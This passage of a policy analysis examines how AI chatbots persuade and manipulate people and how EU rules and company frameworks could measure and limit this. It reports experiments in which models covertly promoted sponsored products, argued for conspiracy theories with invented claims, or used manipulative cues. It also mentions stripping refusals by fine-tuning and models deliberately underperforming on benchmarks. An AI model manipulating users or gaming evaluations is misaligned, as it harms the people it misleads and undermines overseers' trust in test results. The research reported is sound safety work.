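A company could write a more precise tier in METR's style. For example, a model might reach the tier if at least 20 more people in every 100 put most of a test budget into a bad investment after talking to the model than after reading a neutral factsheet. The 20 would be partly arbitrary, like METR's eight hours. But two evaluators with the same data would reach the same answer, and a critic who thought 20 was too high could argue for 10.

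DeepMind may already have such numbers internally. Its framework refers to "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and warn the company before a model reaches a critical level.

### Whether a company can put its threshold out of reach

A company that writes its own threshold can set it so high that no model will ever reach it. It would then test each new model, truthfully report that the model was below the threshold, and release it unchanged. The company has a motive to do this, because reaching a threshold means paying for safeguards and perhaps delaying a product.

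When OpenAI published its first framework, Mowshowitz welcomed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but thought that the critical thresholds seemed too high. He also warned that the framework depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements. The persuasion threshold illustrates his first concern, because it refers to persuading "almost anyone", and a model could mislead half the population without reaching it.

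Companies can also move a threshold once a model gets close. If a model sets off one of DeepMind's alert thresholds but the company judges that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. This can be justified, for example if a test turned out to be too easy, but an outsider who cannot see either number cannot tell whether it was. OpenAI went further in 2025 and removed its persuasion category. The Code now prevents a signatory from removing the category, but not from rewriting its tier.

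Competition makes the problem worse. Fortune reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When DeepMind decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. Each company's reasoning makes some sense, because one more manipulative chatbot adds little danger if people can already use ten. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' products to justify releasing its own.

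Defenders of self-set thresholds can reply that publishing the thresholds lets others compare and challenge them, which has worked to some extent. Fortune published criticism within a day of OpenAI's removal of persuasion, and readers can see that DeepMind has written a level for persuasion while OpenAI's public document has none. Companies also know their models better than a regulator does, which was one of Shavell's reasons for leaving some safety decisions to companies.

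A self-set threshold can also bind the company that wrote it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. That threshold has no number in it either. Roughly, it covers models that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The wording was concrete enough to use because a model in a hacking test either breaks into the system or fails. Persuasion is much harder to classify, as when a conversation leaves someone slightly more inclined to buy a fund.

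Outsiders can also test the models. The research group FAR.AI measures how often models agree to argue for harmful or false positions, and its *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compares models from several companies. In August 2025, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nearly always attempted persuasion on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and did so less often on plainly harmful ones. FAR.AI later found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had become worse, even though Google DeepMind has the most detailed public threshold for manipulation of the three.

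FAR.AI's test measures propensity, but the Code requires tiers of capability. To challenge a company's tier directly, a critic would need to know what the company measures, which control group it uses, and what result would reach the tier. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a threshold that precise for manipulation.

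## What makes a model persuasive, and what a provider can restrict

If a model comes too close to a provider's threshold for manipulation, the provider has to make the model less persuasive or restrict how people use it. Either way, the provider needs to know what makes the model persuasive. Experiments have identified several sources of persuasive power, and some are much easier to restrict than others.

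### Size, training and instructions

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to take a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and access to personal information to measure how each affected persuasion.

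| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

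The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size. They differed in their post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. That difference had a larger effect on persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which the researchers estimate would add 3.19 points.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This worked well for open models but added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies had already post-trained. Training a chatbot to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

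A developer who combined the most effective choices could shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

A provider therefore needs to test persuasion after major changes to post-training as well as when it builds a larger model. If it tested only larger models, it would miss a change like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

### A small model below the compute threshold

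Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, moved opinion by about 6 points on its own. Adding the reward model raised this to about 9 points, which made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives its training compute:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^23

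This is about one thirteenth of the 10^25 operations above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The estimate for GPT-4o is about 3.8 × 10^25, so the presumption would cover it but miss a small model that persuades people just as well.

However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The small chatbot relied on this large model to choose its words, and a regulator could still supervise the large model's provider. If a small reward model worked equally well, no part of the system would be above the threshold.

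Lowering the threshold enough to include Llama-3.1-8B would also bring in many models that nobody has trained to persuade. The Commission's power to designate models individually might not cover a small model with one unusual strength. It may be more practical to enforce the manipulation ban against whoever uses such a model.

Providers that have not signed the Code can also use the result to argue that manipulation is not "specific to" the most capable models. But size still affects persuasiveness. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points.

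### Facts are the main source of persuasive power

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some of the psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

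Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in experiments on voters, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, but became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

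Speed also helps a model persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, champion debaters wrote replies averaging 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a system write at human length and speed, it was 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

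A provider could limit the length of a chatbot's replies, but the limit might have to be severe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that roughly halving the length of a chatbot's replies did not noticeably weaken its effect on belief in conspiracy theories.

Limiting a model's persuasiveness therefore partly means limiting the information it gives. Suppose a model moves opinion by 12 points and its provider wants to reduce that to below 10. If the link between claims and persuasion is causal, leaving out seven claims per conversation would reduce the effect by about 2.1 points, to 9.9. But all seven claims could be true and useful. Someone who asked about a housing policy would then get a less informative answer, and a regulator that required the reduction would be restricting access to accurate information.

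Such a restriction might also do little to prevent harmful actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting people to sign a petition. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine facts with emotional appeals, requests for small commitments and other techniques.

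### Accuracy as a better target

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the choices that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Waldron reports that one of the researchers, David Rand, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

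The false claims do not seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. A provider could therefore try to reduce falsehoods without making its model much worse at honest persuasion.

Providers have good reason to restrict false claims by their models, because users are poor at spotting them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same task as the human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4%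 when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders had smaller effects, raising it to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

A smaller experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), also found that an assistant could persuade people of false answers about as easily as true ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested an accuracy rule. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. With permission to lie, the model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The increase was smaller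 partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it.

The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for rules that regulate only accuracy. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a false connection. The savings chatbot could say that the fund gained in nine of the last ten years without mentioning that it lost half its value in the other. Since the Code defines deception by the false beliefs it produces, a provider should also check what users believe after the conversation.

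Telling a model to be accurate also does not guarantee accuracy. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, yet the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Many political disagreements are also about values or predictions, which no fact-checker can settle.

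### Purchases, donations and lasting effects

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the savings chatbot. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, which they would receive afterwards, from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did.

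The experiment shows that a seller's instructions can make far more difference than the chatbot format alone. Results were similar for all five models tested, which included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants had little at stake in choosing a book, so the result does not show that 61% of people would hand over their savings.

AI can also get people to give money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

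These effects fade. When the same researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

A provider should not dismiss the risk on that basis. A person can transfer savings or vote within minutes of a conversation, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may hear the same argument many times. However, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success at persuading people fell by about one percentage point with each further quiz question, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. People became less willing to follow it after they had confidently rejected one of its false claims. Voters may never get the chance to confidently reject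 a false claim, because political claims are harder to check than quiz answers.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. The 2026 experiments used newer models in long exchanges, which probably explains part of the difference between their results and the meta-analysis. The variation between settings is also a reason for providers to restrict particular uses, since a model that is harmless in one setting may be highly persuasive in another.

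### Refusals

A provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of plainly harmful positions on subjects such as human trafficking and torture. OpenAI's o3 almost always refused, while its GPT-4o tried in most cases. Models that would refuse to help with a harmful act often argued in favour of it.

Newer models still differ widely in what they agree to do. When Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94%, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in only 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. People who talked to GPT-5.2 believed the theory 14.0 points less afterwards, while those who talked to Claude believed it 23.2 points more. A provider can therefore make a powerful, persuasive model refuse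 most such requests.

Refusals work best when the request is obviously harmful. The savings company's request would look legitimate, because it would ask its chatbot to recommend a fund, as thousands of honest companies do. A model that refused all sales work would be useless to those honest companies, so its provider has to train it to refuse particular methods, such as false deadlines.

### Usage rules, monitoring and staged access

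None of these experiments tested usage rules, monitoring or staged access for vetted customers, so the best way to judge how well these safeguards work is to look at how misuse happens.

A rule alone does little against a dishonest customer, but a provider that runs the model on its own computers can often see the customer's instructions. When Salvi and colleagues told some of their chatbots to hide that they were promoting products, participants correctly identified the promoted books only 9.5% of the time, counting those who noticed nothing as zero. A user is unlikely to detect such a campaign, but the provider could search for the instruction to conceal it.

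Monitoring is harder when the instructions look innocent. An automated monitor can flag an invented guarantee but may miss a selection of true facts that creates a false impression. Monitoring would also require providers to read or analyse private conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

Staged access suits the most powerful training methods. To build their reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measurement of how far it had changed someone's opinion. A provider could require identification and an explanation from any customer who uploaded such data to its fine-tuning service. This would burden academic researchers but affect few ordinary businesses, because few need to train a model on changes in political opinion.

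### Limits on memory and personal data

The evidence that AI can persuade people more effectively by using personal data to tailor arguments to each individual is weaker than the widespread fear of it suggests. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to a person were not significantly more persuasive overall than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either. In the much larger UK experiments, personalisation never added more than 1 point. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive.

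A provider that only removed personal data from its model would probably reduce persuasion very little on average, even though the Code names personalised targeting as a method of harmful manipulation.

There are still good reasons to limit memory. The UK experiments gave models details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for an opinion. A companion chatbot may have a year of what a user has confided about debts, illnesses and family quarrels, and we cannot tell from these experiments what it could do with that information. Personal data can also help a company choose whom to exploit. A record that a user's husband had just died and left her some money might not make a sales chatbot more persuasive, but its operator could use the record to decide whom to contact.

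### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. This respects people's right to know, but it does not seem to make them harder to persuade.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, even though most people believed the label they saw.

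*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 UK adults. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label added little information. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

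For the savings chatbot, an equivalent notice would tell users that the company running the chatbot earns a commission on the fund and has instructed the chatbot to recommend it. The model's provider may not know this, so that company would have to supply the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit because a dishonest company could misstate its purpose.

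Other experiments suggest that disclosing a chatbot's purpose does not always help. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled those books "Sponsored". The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not significant. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories just as much when participants knew it would try to change their minds. Seeing the exact instructions, including the order to hide them, may arouse more suspicion than a general warning. People may also see no harm in a sponsored book they like, or in an argument supported by good evidence.

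Labels can work better on other kinds of content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warnings on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied. Labeling a photograph as fake gives people a reason to think the event never happened, but a chatbot's arguments aren't false just because they carry a label. Results for text also vary. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes a study in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect.

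### Why open release removes most safeguards

An open-weight model is one whose provider publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The provider then loses control over most of the safeguards described above.

A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor conversations on someone else's computer or suspend a customer who misuses the model. It can write usage rules into a licence, but it may never learn that someone has broken them. It can no longer release the model in stages after the first public download. Whoever runs the model decides whether it has a memory, how long its replies are and what notice users see.

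Before release, a provider can train a model to refuse harmful requests. This offers some protection because the refusals are part of the weights, but other people can remove them with further training. Costello and colleagues, for example, used a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards this way. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so it could at least restrict access to its fine-tuning service, an option that the developer of an open model does not have.

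The strongest argument for open models is that they let outsiders study AI without a company's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues could separate the effect of model size from the effect of training only because they could apply the same post-training to many open models. Openness also prevents a few companies from deciding alone which causes people may promote with persuasive AI.

The provider has to weigh these benefits before release, because it cannot reverse a release. For an open model, it makes sense to assess persuasion on the assumption that someone will remove the refusals and train the model to persuade. The experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows that this can raise the result from about 6 points to about 9.

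### Persuasion that helps people

A limit on persuasion could also prevent a chatbot from helping people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. A chatbot reduced their belief by answering the particular reasons they gave. The researchers removed possible causes of this effect one at a time. The chatbot still reduced belief when it aimed only to inform, when the conversation was presented as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. Its effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments.

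If a regulator set a flat limit of 10 points, the accurate chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points would exceed it. The limit could also make it harder to undo false beliefs. After a chatbot without safeguards had talked people into a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a second chatbot correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment.

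The evidence that AI can improve people's health habits is more limited. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on behaviour, although AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. This makes AI a plausible aid for health campaigns, which could use it to reach far more people at low cost, but it does not show that a chatbot can get someone to stop smoking permanently.

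Good results also do not justify every method. A false story about a dying patient might persuade more smokers to quit, but it would still deceive them. The conspiracy experiments suggest that a provider can often avoid choosing between honesty and good results, because a chatbot using accurate arguments was nearly as effective as one allowed to lie.

### Limiting the ability or limiting its use

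A provider can try to make the model itself less persuasive, for example by filtering its training data or not rewarding it for changing people's minds. Such a limit does not depend on catching each misuse, and it still offers some protection if someone steals or downloads the model.

Persuasive ability is hard to separate from knowledge and clear explanation. A model that could not assemble evidence for a bad investment would probably struggle to assemble it for a good one. A provider could more easily give up training that directly rewards persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training made commercial models less than a point more persuasive.

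Ordinary post-training may be a better place to intervene. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A provider could compare each new version with the last, treat a rise in persuasiveness and a fall in accuracy as a warning, and correct the problem before release. If providers had to report these comparisons, regulators could check them. Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should address how companies train and optimise their models, and expect future campaign rules to include openness about the aims of post-training.

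By limiting use, a provider can treat a stop-smoking service differently from a company that sells risky funds, even if both use the same model. This preserves more of the benefits, but the provider has to know its customers and what they are doing. If the model stays on the provider's own computers, the best approach is probably to leave most of its knowledge intact, train it to be accurate, and restrict concealed or deceptive uses. The provider of an open-weight model cannot rely on restricting use later, so the model's persuasive ability has to be acceptable before anyone downloads it.

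## Tests of manipulation that could support a legal decision

A provider that must decide whether a model's persuasive ability is acceptable needs evidence that would also convince the AI Office. That evidence has to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, since both can shift opinion. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published probably the most thorough public attempt to measure manipulation. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, and the company uses the same methods in its own safety testing (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

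### How Google DeepMind ran its experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

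- The control group read information cards that favoured one side.
- The "non-explicit steering" group chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions did not mention manipulative techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The "explicit steering" group chatted with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative techniques.

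Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants rated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it.

In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the UK should end tax breaks for private schools. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and could keep an extra bonus of about £1 or stake it on the mix they had chosen. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser, or could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

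The researchers had made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

### Effects on belief and behaviour

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from these counts.

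| Subject and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
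| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where both chat groups changed their beliefs far more often than the card readers did, and more of them staked the bonus. In public policy, both chat groups changed their beliefs and signed petitions more often, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the only significant increase was in flipped beliefs, and only when the model had instructions to manipulate. When the model had just a covert goal, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

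The study reports these comparisons as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than percentages. In finance, 316 people in the explicit steering group strengthened their belief and 328 did not, giving odds of 316/328, or 0.96. The odds among card readers were 99/489, or 0.20. Dividing the unrounded odds gives a ratio of 4.76, although the share of people who strengthened their belief (49% against 17%) was only about three times as large.

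A regulator should be careful with the finance result. It is large partly because the finance cards strengthened belief in only 17% of cases, compared with 58% for the health cards. The health cards quoted supposed customers, which may have made them more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. The model also argued for the stable fund with some people and the risky fund with others, so the averages do not show how well it could sell a bad investment. Participants staked their bonus on their own final mix, so the increase from 52% to 62% is more a measure of willingness to invest than of obedience to the model.

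The weak health result may understate the model's ability. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on health topics made it a less engaging conversation partner, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on those topics. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's full abilities, so a provider would have to repeat the health experiments without those safeguards before relying on the result.

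Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. People in India were more likely to commit themselves to an action in the policy and health experiments, even though they strengthened their beliefs less often. These comparisons combine the chat groups with the card readers, so they show that populations respond differently to persuasion in general, but not necessarily that AI has a larger effect in one country than another. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a provider that submitted only these results to the AI Office would have to explain why they apply to EU populations such as Polish or Portuguese speakers.

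### Why counting manipulative techniques is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, by counting the replies in the policy experiments that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues were:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging another group
- making people doubt the institutions and people around them
- making people doubt their own perception
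- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies in the explicit steering group, where it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% in the group where it had only a covert goal. Even so, the two groups showed no significant difference on any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit instructions did make a significant difference to some beliefs in finance and health, but the researchers did not count cues in those two areas.

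People were less likely to change their beliefs if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if they encountered attacks on another group or doubts about their surroundings. No cue, including these, was significantly associated with behaviour.

These associations do not establish cause and effect. A model may appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. To measure a cue's effect, researchers would have to keep the arguments the same and add that one cue to a random half of the conversations.

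The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act requires a forbidden technique, a material distortion of behaviour and a plausible link between them. A count of manipulative cues is evidence of the technique, and an experiment on people is evidence of the distortion, but the two together may not prove the link. When the model was given only a covert goal, 46% of people who disagreed with it changed sides, compared with 31% of card readers. More than nine in ten of its replies contained no manipulative cue, so ordinary facts and arguments may have been the main reason people changed sides.

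The result also supports the Code's requirement to define risk tiers by capability. A provider that trained its model never to appeal to fear or guilt could truthfully report a large fall in manipulative replies, but the model might still persuade as many people as before.

The results of Akbulut and colleagues do not support using cues in a model's replies as a substitute for measuring its effects on people. They had pointed out that a strong association between cues and effects would give providers a convenient test before release, because it would not require recruiting participants.

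Counting cues is also less objective than it looks. The researchers used another language model as the judge, and it was right in 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of a set chosen to include many borderline ones. Experts who reviewed a small sample of those difficult replies agreed only weakly with the judge and showed no reliable agreement with ordinary people. A company accused of manipulation in 8.8% of its model's replies could reasonably dispute many of the individual labels.

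The study's range of outcomes creates another problem for a legal decision. Akbulut and colleagues see it as a strength that their method produces a detailed profile instead of a single score, but a model either reaches a risk tier or does not. A provider would have to decide beforehand whether, for example, a large effect on beliefs in finance is enough to reach the tier, or whether behaviour must change as well. If it decided after seeing the results, it could pick whichever of the twelve outcomes suited it.

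### Tests that do not need human participants

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so most tests of manipulation use only AI models. They fall into three broad types.

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | False statements, bias or manipulative wording in a single answer | No conversation and no person to influence |
| Simulated users | Techniques the model uses over a conversation | A model playing a person may not react like one |
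| Requests to persuade | Whether the model agrees to argue for something harmful | Does not show whether anyone would be convinced |
| Experiments on people | Changes in belief and behaviour | Cost, time and ethical limits |

A fixed set of questions is the cheapest test to run. Evaluators can put the same questions to every new model overnight and notice if an update has made a model less honest. The results reveal little about how well a model can manipulate people, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and no person takes part in the test.

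Simulated users allow longer conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had a second model play participants with high or low expertise who were either easy or hard to persuade. The tested model used manipulative cues far more often with them than with real people:

| Instructions | With real people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% of replies | 64.5% of replies |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% of replies | 22.3% of replies |
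| Told to help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% of replies |

The researchers think that real and simulated participants behaved differently in the conversations, which probably changed how the model replied. The order was the same in both columns, so simulated users may be good enough to show that one set of instructions produces more manipulation than another. But they are a poor basis for a legal limit such as "no more than 20% of replies", because the model with a covert goal would have failed it with simulated users and easily passed it with real people.

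A request-to-persuade test measures a model's willingness to persuade when asked. PersuSafety, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, examines whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects that decision. Such a test suits a provider that wants to check its model's refusals, but not one worried about requests that look legitimate.

A provider can combine these methods, but it cannot simply choose the cheapest. A recital in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Fixed questions are unlikely to do so for manipulation, except perhaps with a very weak model that cannot hold a coherent conversation, and the Code's safety chapter would not normally cover such a model.

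### How well public benchmarks cover the risk

Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) appear to cover manipulation better than any of the Code's other main risks. *Bench-2-CoP* used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies they test. It links 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

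The 88.2% is misleading, as a breakdown shows:

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Handling images, sound and other formats | 9,502 |
| Conflict with human intentions or values | 813 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |

Only the 642 questions in the last row, about 0.3% of the total, directly concern the ability that the Code requires providers to measure. Most of the questions in the first row are exam questions in which a wrong answer counts as making something up, even though a factual error, such as the wrong date for a treaty, involves no attempt to distort anyone's beliefs. Some questions also count towards more than one category, so the true share linked to manipulation may be below 88.2%.

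The six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, so the paper does not prove that good tests of manipulation are missing everywhere. Its result is mainly a warning to regulators that a provider could attach tens of thousands of benchmark results to its report under the heading "harmful manipulation" without having tested whether its model can manipulate anyone.

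*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about specialised tests. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published it as an external study, so it expresses Vanschoren's opinion and not the Commission's position. He describes the evaluation of harmful manipulation as "in its early stages" and cybersecurity testing as quite mature. His examples of manipulation tests include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, and OpenDeception, which simulates telephone fraud, product promotion and emotional deception.

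MakeMePay has a clear outcome, since the second model either gives the first one money or does not. But the result also depends on how easily the second model is fooled. If its developer made it harder to fool, the first model's score would fall even though its ability to fool people had not changed.

Vanschoren recommends testing in tiers to control costs. Every general-purpose model would undergo a cheap screening, which could include simulated chats to look for signs of manipulation. Models that raised concerns, were generally very capable or would be used in sensitive fields would face more demanding tests. This is sensible as long as the screening flags models when in doubt, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary experiment. But a screening that counts manipulative cues could still miss a model that persuades people mainly with misleading selections of facts.

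He also warns that benchmarks need protection from providers who might game them or deliberately underperform. Precautions include keeping some questions secret and replacing tests regularly, since models can learn the answers to public questions during training.

### An open collection of evidence

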